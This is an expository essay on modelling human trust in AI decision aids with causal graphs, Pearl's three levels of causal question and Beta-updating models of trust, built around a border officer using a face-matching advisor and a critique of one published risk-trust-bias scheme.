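# Human trust in AI decision support as a causal variable: observation, intervention and counterfactuals

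## Trust, reliance and the three kinds of causal question

An AI advisor is a system that recommends a decision, which a person then accepts, checks or rejects. Examples include a system that shows a border officer a face-match result beside a passport photograph and one that gives a loan officer a credit score. Some people follow such advice without checking it, while others check nearly everything. People usually explain this difference by trust, saying, for example, that the border officer accepted the match because she trusted the system.

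The word "because" makes this a causal explanation, and it can cover three separate claims. First, officers with more trust may accept more advice. Second, raising or lowering an officer's trust may change how much advice she accepts. Third, an officer might not have accepted a particular piece of advice, such as advice to admit a traveller who was using someone else's passport, had she trusted the system less. A border service planning a course to make its officers more sceptical needs the second claim, and an inquiry into a single failure needs the third. A survey showing that more trusting officers accept more advice does not by itself support either of these.

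### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Research on trust in machines is older than current AI. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews work on autopilots, process control and similar systems, and begins with cases where people and machines worked together badly. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

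All of these are cases of reliance or its absence. Reliance is the act of following the advice (or leaving the autopilot on), and an observer can record it. Trust is the person's attitude or expectation that the system will serve her goal under uncertainty. It is a latent variable, which researchers have to infer from ratings or behaviour.

A system's trustworthiness is how well it actually does what a person trusts it to do. The word means more when applied to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists competence and commitment as clear conditions for a trustworthy person, and reports a dispute over whether she must also have the right motive, such as caring about the one who trusts her. Lee and See use the word for an automated system's capability alone, which suits a face matcher. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, trust that falls short of it distrust, and trust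 that matches it calibrated.

Calibrated trust still does not guarantee appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An officer may know exactly how often the matcher errs without knowing which of today's results are wrong. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that does no better than a coin toss overall. If an explanation reveals that this model is usually right about some kinds of loan applicant and usually wrong about the rest, a loan officer can reasonably trust it on the applicants it handles well, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

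Reliance can occur without trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) point out in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* that people cooperate with colleagues they do not trust when a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, or when they have no alternative. Similarly, the officer might think the face matcher is poor but accept its result because the manual desk is closed, her own screen does not show the photograph, and three hundred people are waiting. A log of her decisions would look the same as that of an officer who trusted the system completely.

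Trust can also fail to produce reliance, most obviously when the stakes are too high. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, give the example of a homeowner who says she trusts her security system to detect intruders, but still asks a friend to check the house when she goes away for a month. Likewise, an officer who accepts matches all day may call a colleague over when the passport bears the name of a wanted man. Her opinion of the matcher has not changed, but her perceived risk has. Perceived risk means what she believes she could lose by following bad advice, and how likely she thinks that is. Lee and See add practical obstacles: an operator who trusts a system and means to use it may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. They therefore write that trust "guides – but does not completely determine" reliance.

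### Three definitions of trust

The literature has no single definition of trust, and the differences matter here because adopting some definitions settles part of the causal question before anyone has collected data.

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help her reach her goals when she is unsure of the outcome and could be harmed by it. They place this attitude in a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. The officer believes that the matcher has rarely been wrong, expects it to help her with the next traveller, intends to accept its result, and presses the button. Trust is her expectation that the matcher will help, and reliance is her act of pressing the button.

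Mayer and colleagues, who wrote about trust between people in organisations, put trust one step further along. They define it as a person's willingness to let someone else's conduct harm her, because she expects that person to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control them. They distinguish this willingness to take a risk from actually taking it. They also restrict the definition to trust in a party whom the person perceives as acting with volition, which is an awkward fit for a face matcher. Jacovi and colleagues deal with this problem by counting as AI only those automated systems to which the user attributes intent, but probably few border officers think of a face matcher that way.

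The third definition treats trust as a subjective probability. Gambetta (1988) held in *Trust* that we trust someone when we think the probability that they will act to our benefit, or at least not to our detriment, is "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation". Furlong's paper on trust in economic thought describes a similar, purely calculative theory in which people form subjective probabilities about what others will do. This definition suits modelling because a probability can be used directly in an equation.

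Mayer and colleagues object that such definitions come close to mere predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is perfectly predictable, but this does not make employees more willing to bring him bad news. The objection seems right about predictability, but it barely affects Gambetta's definition, which concerns the probability of *beneficial* conduct. For the punishing boss, that probability would be near zero. The words "high enough" are a bigger problem, because the definition then conflates an expectation with a threshold for acting on it, and the threshold depends on what is at stake. An officer who gives the matcher a 95% chance of being right might "trust" it with a tourist but not with a murder suspect, even though her expectation is the same in both cases.

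Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile the attitude with the willingness by placing the attitude first. A person weighs her attitude towards the system against the perceived risk and forms an intention to rely on it or not. This order is sensible, but the terms are unfortunate because they call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and the intention "trust". Two papers that both report an effect "of trust" may therefore be about different variables.

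The later in the chain a definition places trust, the less there is to discover about its effect on reliance. Some authors, whom Lee and See also review, define trust as the behaviour itself, or as the state of risk that the behaviour creates. On that definition trust and reliance cannot occur separately, so "trust causes reliance" is an empty claim. If trust is willingness to rely, little separates the two, but workload or a configuration error can still prevent reliance. If trust is an attitude, the two can also differ for the officer with no alternative and the officer with the wanted man's passport, so we need evidence to know how trust affects reliance. The officer example below uses "trust" in this sense.

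### A causal graph of the border officers

Suppose a camera at a border post compares each traveller's face with the passport photograph, and an AI advisor recommends that the officer treat the two as a match or a mismatch. Half the officers are novices (K = 1) and half are experts (K = 0). Each officer's trust in the advisor is either high (T = 1) or low (T = 0). For each traveller, the officer either accepts the advice without checking it (R = 1) or does not (R = 0). The numbers are invented.

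| | Novices (K = 1) | Experts (K = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all officers | 50% | 50% |
| Share with high trust (T = 1) | 80% | 20% |
| Probability of accepting without checking, high trust | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability of accepting without checking, low trust | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Giving each variable only two values hides some distinctions. Jacovi and colleagues separate distrust, which includes a belief that the system may act against one's interest, from a simple absence of trust, but T = 0 covers both. Similarly, R = 0 covers both an officer who overrules the advice and one who checks it and then agrees with it.

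The causal assumptions fit in a small diagram:

```
        K   (novice or expert)
       / \
      v   v
      T --> R
(trust)     (accepts without checking)
```

This is a causal graph, in which nodes are variables, arrows represent direct causal effects, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023) write in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* that X has a causal effect on Y if intervening to set X to one value gives Y a different probability distribution than setting X to another. The arrow from K to T means experience affects trust, perhaps because experts have seen the matcher fail. The arrow from K to R means experience also affects acceptance other than through trust (a novice may doubt her own ability to match faces, whatever she thinks of the machine). The arrow from T to R represents the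 disputed effect of trust on acceptance.

K is a confounder of T and R. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Ganguly and colleagues use the example of the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel prizes. Eating chocolate doesn't win prizes, but prosperity could well raise both. A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. For example, vitamin C is the mediator through which citrus fruit protected sailors from scurvy. One variable can have different roles in different questions. In the officer graph, T is the supposed cause when the question is about trust and acceptance, but it is a mediator when the question is why novices accept more advice than experts, because part of K's effect on R runs through T.

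The diagram's strongest assumptions are its missing arrows. It has no arrow from R back to T, which is reasonable for a single decision but doubtful over a month, since an officer who accepts hundreds of results without mishap may come to trust the system more. The diagram also assumes that no fourth variable affects both T and R, such as a supervisor who praises the matcher and presses everyone to keep the queue moving. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, discusses a graph of this shape and notes that it has no testable implications. Every pair of variables has an arrow between them, so any pattern in the data on K, T and R would fit. Anyone who uses the graph therefore has to defend it with outside knowledge, such as how the border service trains its officers.

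### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to make such graphs a mathematical tool, sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. The corresponding activities are seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, derive all three from one object, a structural causal model, which adds functions to the graph. For the officers it has three:

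K = f_K(U_K)

T = f_T(K, U_T)

R = f_R(K, T, U_R)

Each function determines one variable from its direct causes and a background term U. The background terms represent whatever the model leaves out, such as temperament, tiredness or the traveller's appearance. Together, their values determine every other variable in the model. The probabilities arise because these values vary between officers and between travellers. The 0.9 in the table means that, in 90% of decisions by trusting novices, U_R has a value that leads to acceptance.

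Observing trust does not change the model's functions. P(R = 1 | T = 1) is the probability of acceptance among officers who happen to have high trust, and it can be estimated as the share of those officers who accept. These officers are not representative of the force, because most novices have high trust and most experts do not.

P(R = 1 | do(T = 1)) is the probability of acceptance if something outside the model sets every officer's trust to high, whatever would normally have determined it. This intervention replaces the function f_T with T = 1 and leaves the other functions and the background terms unchanged, which removes the arrow from K to T. Half the officers are still novices, but every officer now has high trust.

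Bareinboim and colleagues use a pair of dice to show that observing one variable can be very informative about another even when setting it has no effect. Someone who learns that the sum of the dice is 2 knows that the difference between them is 0, since both dice must show a one. But if we set the sum to 2 by having an observer report 2 whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is 0 stays at 1/6.

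Trust is harder to set than a reported sum because experimenters cannot directly set an officer's T to 1. They vary a manipulation, such as the system's accuracy or the wording of its advice, in the hope that trust will change. The expression do(T = 1) defines the quantity they want to know, but it doesn't specify how to set T to 1.

Imagining concerns cases that have already happened. For example, among officers who had high trust and accepted the advice, what share would not have accepted it had their trust been low? In symbols, this is P(R_{T=0} = 0 | T = 1, R = 1), where R_{T=0} is the value R would have taken had T been 0. The expression gives the probability of a hypothetical outcome, given what happened. To evaluate it, one uses the known facts to narrow down the background terms, sets T to 0, and recalculates R *with the same background terms*. The officer, her tiredness and the traveller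 in front of her must all stay the same.

A less demanding kind of counterfactual conditions on actual trust but not on the actual decision. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives the general form, which is the distribution of an outcome under one treatment among people who in fact had another. For the officers, this would be the acceptance rate among the trusting ones if their trust had been low.

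The word "counterfactual" has a second use in AI research that invites confusion, particularly since AI advisors may come with explanations. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) warn in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* that a "counterfactual explanation" is the smallest change to an input that would alter a classifier's output. For example, "With better lighting the system would have reported a match" describes how the software behaves, not whether the officer would have decided differently with less trust.

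### Why answers do not carry upward

Researchers could answer questions at every level with a full structural model, but they almost never have one. They have data, and Pearl's central point is that data from a lower level are not in general enough to answer a question from a higher one. He gives the example of predicting what would happen if a shop doubled a price. The shop's old sales records may include days when the price was high, but it was high for some reason, and customers may respond quite differently if the shop doubles it for another reason.

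Trust surveys have the same weakness. Suppose a survey finds that officers who trust the AI more also accept more of its advice. Trust may cause the acceptance, or inexperience may cause both while trust has no effect. If the survey measured only trust and acceptance, both explanations could produce the same results. Surveying ten times as many officers would then estimate the association more precisely without showing which explanation is right. A campaign to lower trust would reduce acceptance only if trust causes it.

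The error can even reverse the sign of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to some disease. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with a certain symptom, and in this population only resistant patients have that symptom. Someone who merely watches sees 74% of those who take the drug survive and 32% of those who do not, and the drug looks excellent. But if a health official gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, against 40% if nobody took it. The patients who took the drug did well mainly because of who they were. (The officers' numbers contain no such reversal, since high trust goes with more acceptance among novices and experts alike.)

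This extends beyond one contrived example. Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem that, for almost all structural causal models, the information at one level leaves questions at the levels above it undetermined. "Almost all" is a technical term here: exceptions exist, but they form a set of measure zero, so one should not count on having one.

The step from doing to imagining is harder because experiments are not enough. Pearl's reason is that nobody can re-run a trial on patients who have already had the drug to see how they fare without it. Suppose a perfect experiment set the expert officers' trust directly and found the acceptance rates in the table, 0.5 with high trust and 0.3 with low. Every decision that ends in acceptance under low trust might also end in acceptance under high trust, with high trust adding some more. Alternatively, some officers might check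 *more* carefully when they trust the system, while a larger number check less carefully. Both possibilities produce the same two rates, but they differ in how many of the acceptances under high trust would not have happened under low trust, which is what someone investigating one bad decision would want to know.

The drug example also illustrates counterfactuals. Of the patients who did not take the drug and died, only about 2% would have lived had they taken it, while about 90% of those who survived without it would have died had they taken it. The survival rates of 25% and 40% do not determine these shares, which Bareinboim and colleagues can compute only because they wrote the model themselves.

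Some philosophers and statisticians think this is a reason to avoid such questions. Bareinboim and colleagues mention the statistician Philip Dawid, who has expressed doubts about whether the counterfactual level is meaningful. They reply that anyone who accepts that a structural causal model describes the situation has already accepted that counterfactuals have definite values, known or not. That is fair, but a sceptic can decline to accept the model, which is a reasonable position when it describes a person's decisions. Accepting the model requires believing that there is a fact about what this officer would have done if her state of mind had been altered in one respect.

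Assumptions can close the gap. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that, in general, conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those that suffice for associations. If the officer graph is correct and the border service records who is a novice, observation alone is enough to work out the effect of setting trust, because one can compare officers of equal experience. Counterfactuals need assumptions about the functions themselves. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) covers what can still be concluded when those assumptions are too weak to give a single answer, which is often a range within which the answer must lie.

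## A scheme that puts trust on all three causal levels

Lai, Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in *Risk, Trust, and Bias*, proposed a scheme that includes human trust at each of Pearl's three levels. They work on biometrics at the University of Calgary and at Defence Research and Development Canada. Their main example, which is similar to the border officer's case, is a checkpoint where software validates passports and compares faces, and an operator makes the final decision with its help. They criticize earlier work for mostly treating risk, trust and bias separately, although each can affect the others. For instance, an operator who trusts the software too much is more likely to admit someone wrongly, and a known weakness of the software may make her trust it less.

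The proposal is specific enough to check each formula. Several need repair, and the experiments concern the software's errors rather than people's trust in it.

### Risk, trust and bias as numbers

Lai and colleagues define risk as a function of the harm an event would do and its probability, or Risk = F(Impact, Probability). In their experiments, they multiply the cost of each way the software can go wrong by its probability, then add up the results. Unlike perceived risk, this measure does not depend on the officer's opinion of what she could lose.

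They define trust as the subjective probability with which one party expects another to perform an action on which the first party's goal depends. Trustworthiness is the corresponding objective probability. Gambetta's definition belongs to the same family. *Risk and Trust* (2012), a chapter in a handbook of risk theory, sorts philosophical views of the two concepts into three families. One of these, which draws on Hobbes, treats trust as a kind of risk assessment about another person's behaviour.

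On such a view, part of the link between trust and risk is true by definition. An officer who gives a match a 0.95 probability of being right must give it a 0.05 probability of being wrong, and multiplying that by the loss from an error gives a risk, but neither number caused the other. Lai and colleagues recommend deriving trust from risk, which adds to the difficulty, because nobody can change one and observe its effect on the other if an analyst computes trust from risk. The causal question only makes sense if trust is the officer's belief and risk is what the border post actually stands to lose.

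For a face-match decision, Lai and colleagues write Trust = P(Accept). They explain that this means the probability that accepting is *correct*, but a reader who sees only the formula would take it to mean the probability that the officer accepts, which is reliance. The two probabilities can differ widely. An expert with high trust accepts only half of the matcher's results without checking, yet she may well think that 95% of them are right. If trust were the acceptance rate, "trust causes reliance" would again be an empty claim. A safer formula is Trust = P_officer(the advice is correct), where the subscript marks whose probability it is. Lai and colleagues' rule for accepting without checking also requires the probability of being correct, since the officer should accept when it exceeds a threshold based on the burden of checking and the harm from an error.

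Their formula for the bias of trust is

Bias_Trust = Trust − Trust′

where Trust is the baseline and Trust′ is trust given some knowledge about the system. Suppose an officer normally puts 0.95 on a match, and lowers this to 0.85 for elderly travellers after learning that the matcher does worse on them. Her bias of trust is 0.10 (a positive value means that trust fell). "Bias" is an odd word for this. Lai and colleagues' own general definition of bias is a systematic tendency to over- or underestimate something, and if the matcher really is right about 85% of elderly travellers, she has just *stopped* overestimating it. Trust minus trustworthiness would fit that definition better. What their formula measures is how far a piece of information moved her.

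### The entries for risk and trust

Lai and colleagues combine the three measures in what they call orders. A first-order entry is one measure alone, such as the risk of some event. A second-order entry relates two measures, as in R(T), the risk caused by trust. A third-order entry adds the remaining measure as a condition, so R(T|B) is the risk of trust in the presence of bias. Some of the six third-order combinations are hard to put into plain words. For example, T(B|R), the trust of bias given the risk, has no obvious meaning at a checkpoint.

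The taxonomy table in *Risk, Trust, and Bias* applies Pearl's hierarchy to these combinations. Its entries for risk and trust are below, with ρ for a level of risk because R already stands for the officer's acceptance of advice.

Association: P(ρ | t)

Intervention: P(ρ | do(t, x))

Counterfactual: P(ρ_t | t′, ρ′)

The association entry is the probability that risk is at level ρ when operators happen to have trust t. A border service could estimate it by comparing risk at posts where officers trust the AI more with risk at posts where they trust it less.

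The intervention entry should give the probability of ρ after something outside the model sets trust to t (whether anyone can set trust directly is a separate problem). But the do bracket closes after x, so the expression also sets X, the event whose risk is in question. This may be just a misplaced bracket, since other rows of the table put the condition outside the bracket, as does Pearl's original P(y | do(x), z).

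A small calculation with the expert officers shows why the bracket matters. Suppose the matcher has wrongly passed an impostor, admitting him causes a loss of 10 units, and any officer who checks will catch him. If the experts' acceptance rates hold for this case, the expected loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5 with high trust and 0.3 × 10 = 3 with low trust, so high trust adds 2 units. Now let X be the admission of the impostor. Setting X admits him whatever the officer thinks of the matcher, so the loss is always 10 and trust has no effect on it.

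Moving the bracket does not fully solve this, because P(ρ | do(t), x) means setting trust and then looking only at cases where x occurred. If x is the admission of the impostor, the loss is 10 in every such case. The extra condition has to be something that trust cannot change, such as the officer's experience. The entry should read P(ρ | do(t)) for the whole force, or P(ρ | do(t), k) for officers with experience k.

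The formula in the counterfactual entry is correct, but the accompanying text changes X when it should change T, probably because Pearl's template uses X for the cause. The entry should describe the probability that risk would have been ρ had trust been t, given that trust was in fact t′ and risk was ρ′. An inquiry might ask this after a trusting officer let an impostor through. If X were changed instead, the question would be whether the loss would have been smaller had the impostor stayed outside, and the answer would be yes whatever the officer's level of trust.

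All three entries also have the problem that risk, when it means loss times probability, is an average over many cases and has no value for a single traveller. A variable in a causal graph needs a value in each case, such as whether this officer has high trust or whether this impostor gets in. The simplest remedy is to add the loss to the graph as a variable L and define the risk of trust as the expected loss, E[L | do(T = t)]. The 5 and 3 units above are two such expected losses. Calculating them also required the officer's acceptance rate, for which the scheme has no separate variable. Because an officer's trust affects the loss only through what she does (R), the graph needs at least the chain T → R → L.

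### Six graphs in one table

Lai and colleagues define a causal network as a directed acyclic graph whose arrows represent direct causal influence. But their scheme has arrows in both directions between each pair of measures, such as trust and risk, so it is not acyclic.

The table is better read as a list of alternatives. Choosing one direction for each of the three pairs gives 2³ = 8 graphs, of which two are cyclic and six are acyclic. We cannot tell from data on risk, trust and bias alone which of the six is right, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables fits any pattern in the data. The choice still matters to a border service, since a course that makes officers more sceptical can reduce losses only if trust affects losses.

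A causal model can include both the effect of trust on losses and the effect of losses on trust if it treats each day's values as separate variables. Trust on Monday may affect Monday's losses, which may affect trust on Tuesday. Because Monday's trust and Tuesday's trust are different variables, these effects don't form a cycle.

### What the experiments measured

Lai and colleagues set out to "empirically prove" that risk, trust and bias regulate the performance of such systems. One of their two demonstrations is a Bayesian network for passport checks, with nodes for the reliability of the document's source, the validity of the document, the outcome of the check, and the credibility of that outcome. They ask how likely a document is to be valid if its source has low reliability but the outcome has high credibility, and answer that it is very likely valid. They also call the node for a valid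 document "Trusted ID", so "trust" here is a property of a passport. Their question is also one of seeing, since it concerns what to believe about a document after learning two facts about it.

Their other demonstration uses FERET, a database of 14,126 face images of 1,199 people. *Assessing Risks of Biases in Cognitive Decision Support Systems* (2020), the companion paper, gives the details. The researchers extracted facial features with a pre-trained neural network, ResNet50, and compared errors by year of birth, gender, ethnicity, glasses, beard and moustache. They report that accuracy decreased by 17.65% between people born in the 1920s and people born in the 1980s.

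They then turned error rates into risks. The false match rate (FMR) is how often the system accepts an impostor, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is how often it rejects a genuine traveller. They assumed that a false match costs ten times as much as a false non-match, and that 90% of travellers are genuine. For each group,

Risk = 10 × FMR × 0.1 + 1 × FNMR × 0.9

For people born in the 1930s they give

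10 × 0.0208 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.0012 × 0.9 = 0.02188

The arithmetic is correct, but the two error rates seem to have changed places. The companion paper gives this group an FNMR of 0.0208 and an FMR of 0.0012. With those values the formula yields

10 × 0.0012 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.0208 × 0.9 = 0.01992

The corrected total risk is only 9% lower than the published one, but 94% of it comes from stopping genuine travellers, whereas 95% of the published risk comes from admitting impostors. Stopping genuine travellers is a problem of queues and annoyance more than of security.

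Lai and colleagues calculate an individual's risk by adding up the risks for all six of the person's attributes. This also seems wrong, because each attribute's risk already includes the matcher's ordinary error rate. An unbiased matcher with a risk of 0.02 for every group would give each person a total of 0.12.

None of these numbers involves an officer. The diagram for the face experiment includes the operator's bias, which is supposed to affect trust, but the companion paper says that this bias "was not evaluated". Lai and colleagues neither measured nor manipulated any person's trust, and they computed no do() expression or counterfactual about it. They say that analysing a causal network is outside the paper's scope. Even their results on faces are associations. Staff at a border post can ask travellers to take off their glasses, so they might want to know the error rate under do(no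 glasses). The error rate among people who were not wearing glasses could differ from that rate if, say, those people were younger than the rest.

### When a Bayesian network is causal

A Bayesian network consists of an acyclic graph and a table for each variable, which lists the variable's probabilities given its parents (the variables with arrows into it). Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any combination of values. For the officers,

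P(k, t, r) = P(k) × P(t | k) × P(r | k, t)

This stores a joint distribution compactly and is enough to answer any observational question. But the arrows don't have to point from causes to effects.

In the officer example, half of all officers have high trust, and novices make up 80% of the trusting officers and 20% of the others. If we consider only experience and trust, we can use these figures to fill in the tables for a network with the arrow reversed, from T to K. This network gives the same joint distribution as the original: 40% trusting novices, 10% wary novices, 10% trusting experts and 40% wary experts. No survey of experience and trust could therefore distinguish the two networks.

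The two networks predict different effects of an intervention. Suppose a training course gives every officer high trust. If the arrow runs from K to T, half the officers are still novices afterwards. If it runs from T to K, 80% are, so the course has turned experts into novices. We reject the second network because of what we know from outside the survey about how people gain experience. The wrong network is much less obvious when the variables are risk and trust.

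What makes a network causal is an added claim: setting a variable replaces that variable's own table and leaves all the others as they were. For an intervention on trust,

P(k, r | do(t)) = P(k) × P(r | k, t)

The factor P(t | k) has dropped out. Keeping the other two factors the same is an assumption about the border post, and it could be false. If the course that raised trust also taught officers to compare faces, P(r | k, t) would change as well. Lai and colleagues call their arrows causal, but defining them that way doesn't show that the other factors would stay the same.

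Counterfactuals require further assumptions. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) considers statements that combine what happened with what would have happened, such as "trust was low and the officer checked, but with high trust she would have accepted". This statement involves one variable under two different settings of its parents, which a standard Bayesian network never has to handle. If we assume that the two outcomes are independent, the statement fits a share of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of decisions by experts with low trust. According to the paper, such independence is not always appropriate, and it looks doubtful here, since the same tiredness and the same traveller would influence the officer under either level of trust. If high trust never made anyone check a decision they would have accepted under low trust, the share would be 0.2.

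The two kinds of network are easy to confuse in applied work. *Exploiting the Capabilities of Bayesian Networks for Engineering Risk Assessment* (2021) describes a decade in which risk analysts did causal reasoning "through associations", asking how new evidence about one event should change their belief about another. The paper contrasts this with reasoning through interventions.

The Calgary group's later work has the same weakness. In *Machine Reasoning to Assess Pandemics Risks*, Lai and Yanushkevich (2020) built what they call a Bayesian causal network from a survey of 382 volunteers after a COVID-19 outbreak on the aircraft carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt*. Of those who wore face covers, 55.83% had been infected, compared with 80.81% of those who did not. They turned this difference into a "preventive index" of 1 + (80.81 − 55.83)/80.81 = 1.3091, where values above 1 count as protection,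 and multiplied the indices of all the measures a person took. Cleaning one's workspace had an index of 0.8921, because 63.52% of those who did it had been infected, compared with 57.33% of those who did not.

If this association were causal, cleaning a workspace would make infection more likely. That is possible, but people may also have started cleaning because their neighbours were ill, or those who cleaned may have worked in more crowded parts of the ship. The same doubts apply to the result for face covers, although fewer readers will raise them because it looks sensible.

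Trust plays little part in this later work. Lai and Yanushkevich name it as one of the measures for judging a decision support system, but do not model it. *Biometric-Enabled Decision Support Platform with Risk Assessment*, a Calgary thesis, applies the risk, trust and bias measures to a system that detects stress from physiological signals, and reports giving the operator a risk assessment. A natural next step would be to test experimentally whether seeing that assessment changes the operator's trust, and then her decisions.

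### Tables with uncertain numbers

Adding trust to a network requires filling in tables for which there may be hardly any data. Lai and colleagues list seven kinds of network that differ in what the tables contain. An ordinary Bayesian network has one probability in each cell, imprecise and interval networks have a range, and fuzzy networks have a range with gradual boundaries. A credal network amounts to a set of Bayesian networks with the same graph but different numbers. Dempster–Shafer networks have a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate, called belief and plausibility, and subjective networks have opinions that include a degree of uncertainty. Lai and colleagues recommend ordinary probabilities when data are abundant, intervals when data on some variables are scarce, and Dempster–Shafer weights from an expert when there are almost no data.

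An ordinary Bayesian network assumes independence only where arrows are missing. The officer network has an arrow between every pair of its three variables, so it assumes no independence among them. Their claim that the ordinary Bayesian network is limited by an assumption that events are independent is therefore too strong.

The ranges are useful for trust. Suppose the border service knows only that between 10% and 30% of its experts have high trust. The share of experts' decisions that end in unchecked acceptance is 0.3 + 0.2 × (the share of experts with high trust), so it lies between 0.32 and 0.36. Reporting 0.34 alone would hide how little the service knows. A subjective network could also distinguish an officer who has watched the matcher for a year and thinks it is right half the time from one who started this morning and has no idea how often it is right. Both might put the probability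 at 0.5, but one bad result should change the newcomer's estimate much more.

Ranges in the tables do not express uncertainty about the direction of the arrows, because every network in a credal set has the same graph. An analyst who is unsure which of the six graphs of risk, trust and bias is right has to calculate the effect of trust on risk under each one and report the whole spread. That spread would include zero, since the arrow runs from risk to trust in three of the graphs.

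## Models in which trust changes with experience

The officer table gives each officer a fixed level of trust, but a real officer's trust will depend partly on how the matcher has performed so far. Models that allow for this treat the officer's trust before each traveller as a separate variable.

Researchers have modelled how trust changes with experience in three main ways: by counting an advisor's successes and failures, by inferring a hidden state of trust from people's decisions, and by using the mathematics of quantum theory. Some of these models predict people's next rating or decision quite well, though a model can do this from associations alone.

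### Counting successes and failures

Suppose the matcher is right with some probability p, which a new officer does not know. A Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), can describe her uncertainty about p. Its density at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). Beta(2, 2) is a broad hump with a mean of 0.5, which suits someone who thinks the matcher could be good or bad but is probably neither perfect nor useless.

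By Bayes' theorem, each success she sees adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. After 8 successes and 2 failures she has Beta(10, 4), which gives a probability of 10/14 = 0.71 that the next result will be right. This is lower than the 80% she has observed because it also includes her initial opinion, Beta(2, 2). If she gives each failure double weight, she has Beta(10, 6), with a mean of 10/16 = 0.63.

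Double weight is one way to represent the common finding that people lose trust faster than they gain it, but ordinary updating already produces some of this asymmetry. From Beta(10, 4), one more success raises the mean from 0.714 to 11/15 = 0.733, while one more failure lowers it to 10/15 = 0.667. The fall is 2.5 times as large as the rise, even though each event counts once, because someone who already expects success learns little from another one. In general, the ratio of fall to rise is m/(1 − m), where m is the current mean.

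Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tracked 75 people's trust in an automated aid over 40 trials each. In each trial, a participant said which of two pictures she had seen earlier, received the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. The participant then rated her trust in the aid on a slider from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant's group.

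A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, depending on the participant's own answers, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points. Yang and colleagues made two comparisons in which only the aid's correctness differed, and the fall was 2.6 times the rise in one and 3.1 times in the other. Ordinary Beta updating gives these ratios when the mean is 0.72 and 0.76 respectively, both within the range of the groups' final trust. So the asymmetry does not by itself show that people give failures extra weight.

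The final ratings allow a rough comparison. The two right-hand columns below show the results of applying the Beta rule, starting from Beta(2, 2), to 28, 32 and 36 successes in 40 trials.

| Aid's reliability | Average trust after 40 trials | Beta mean × 100, failures count once | Beta mean × 100, failures count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 68 | 54 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 77 | 65 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 86 | 79 |

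The reported averages all lie between the predictions of the two versions of the rule. This is encouraging, but Beta(2, 2) is an arbitrary starting point, and people differed a lot (the standard deviation in the 70% group was 25.7 points). Slider ratings also can't be read as probabilities, since the 80% group scored only 54 and 56 on two longer trust questionnaires. Yang and colleagues say that a fuller Beta model by Guo and Yang predicts moment-to-moment trust better than earlier models.

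People could arrive at similar trust estimates without using Bayes' theorem. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) argues that people average their experiences. Some averaging rules are hard to distinguish from Bayesian updating, because the mean of a Beta posterior is itself a weighted average of the initial opinion and the observed success rate.

Two of the results do not fit a simple count of correct and wrong recommendations. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant had first chosen the wrong picture and then followed the aid, but by only 1.2 points when her first choice was already right. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led the participant to abandon a correct answer, and by 3.7 points when she kept it. Yang and colleagues call this second result outcome bias, since the aid was equally wrong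 in both cases.

The outcome bias has another possible explanation. Participants decided whether to follow the aid, and they may have followed it mostly when their trust was high. Under the Beta rule, a failure lowers trust more when trust is higher beforehand. Trust before the trial could therefore be a confounder, affecting both whether a participant followed the bad advice and how far her rating then fell.

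The experimenters chose how reliable each group's aid was, so the results are evidence that an aid's performance affects trust. The Beta model covers only this effect. Predicting what an officer will do requires an extra rule, which does not follow from data on how trust changes. One such rule is "accept the result if the mean is above 0.7". Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies that support a different one, that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves.

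The Beta model also shows how reliance can affect trust. Suppose two officers start from Beta(2, 2) and see the same ten travellers, and the matcher is right about eight of them. One officer checks every result, so her mean becomes 10/14 = 0.71. The other accepts every result and is never told about the two errors, so she counts ten successes and her mean becomes 12/14 = 0.86. A survey would find that the officer who relies on the matcher more also trusts it more, but here the difference in reliance caused the difference in trust. Participants in the picture experiment could not diverge in this way, because they found out after every trial whether their answer was correct.

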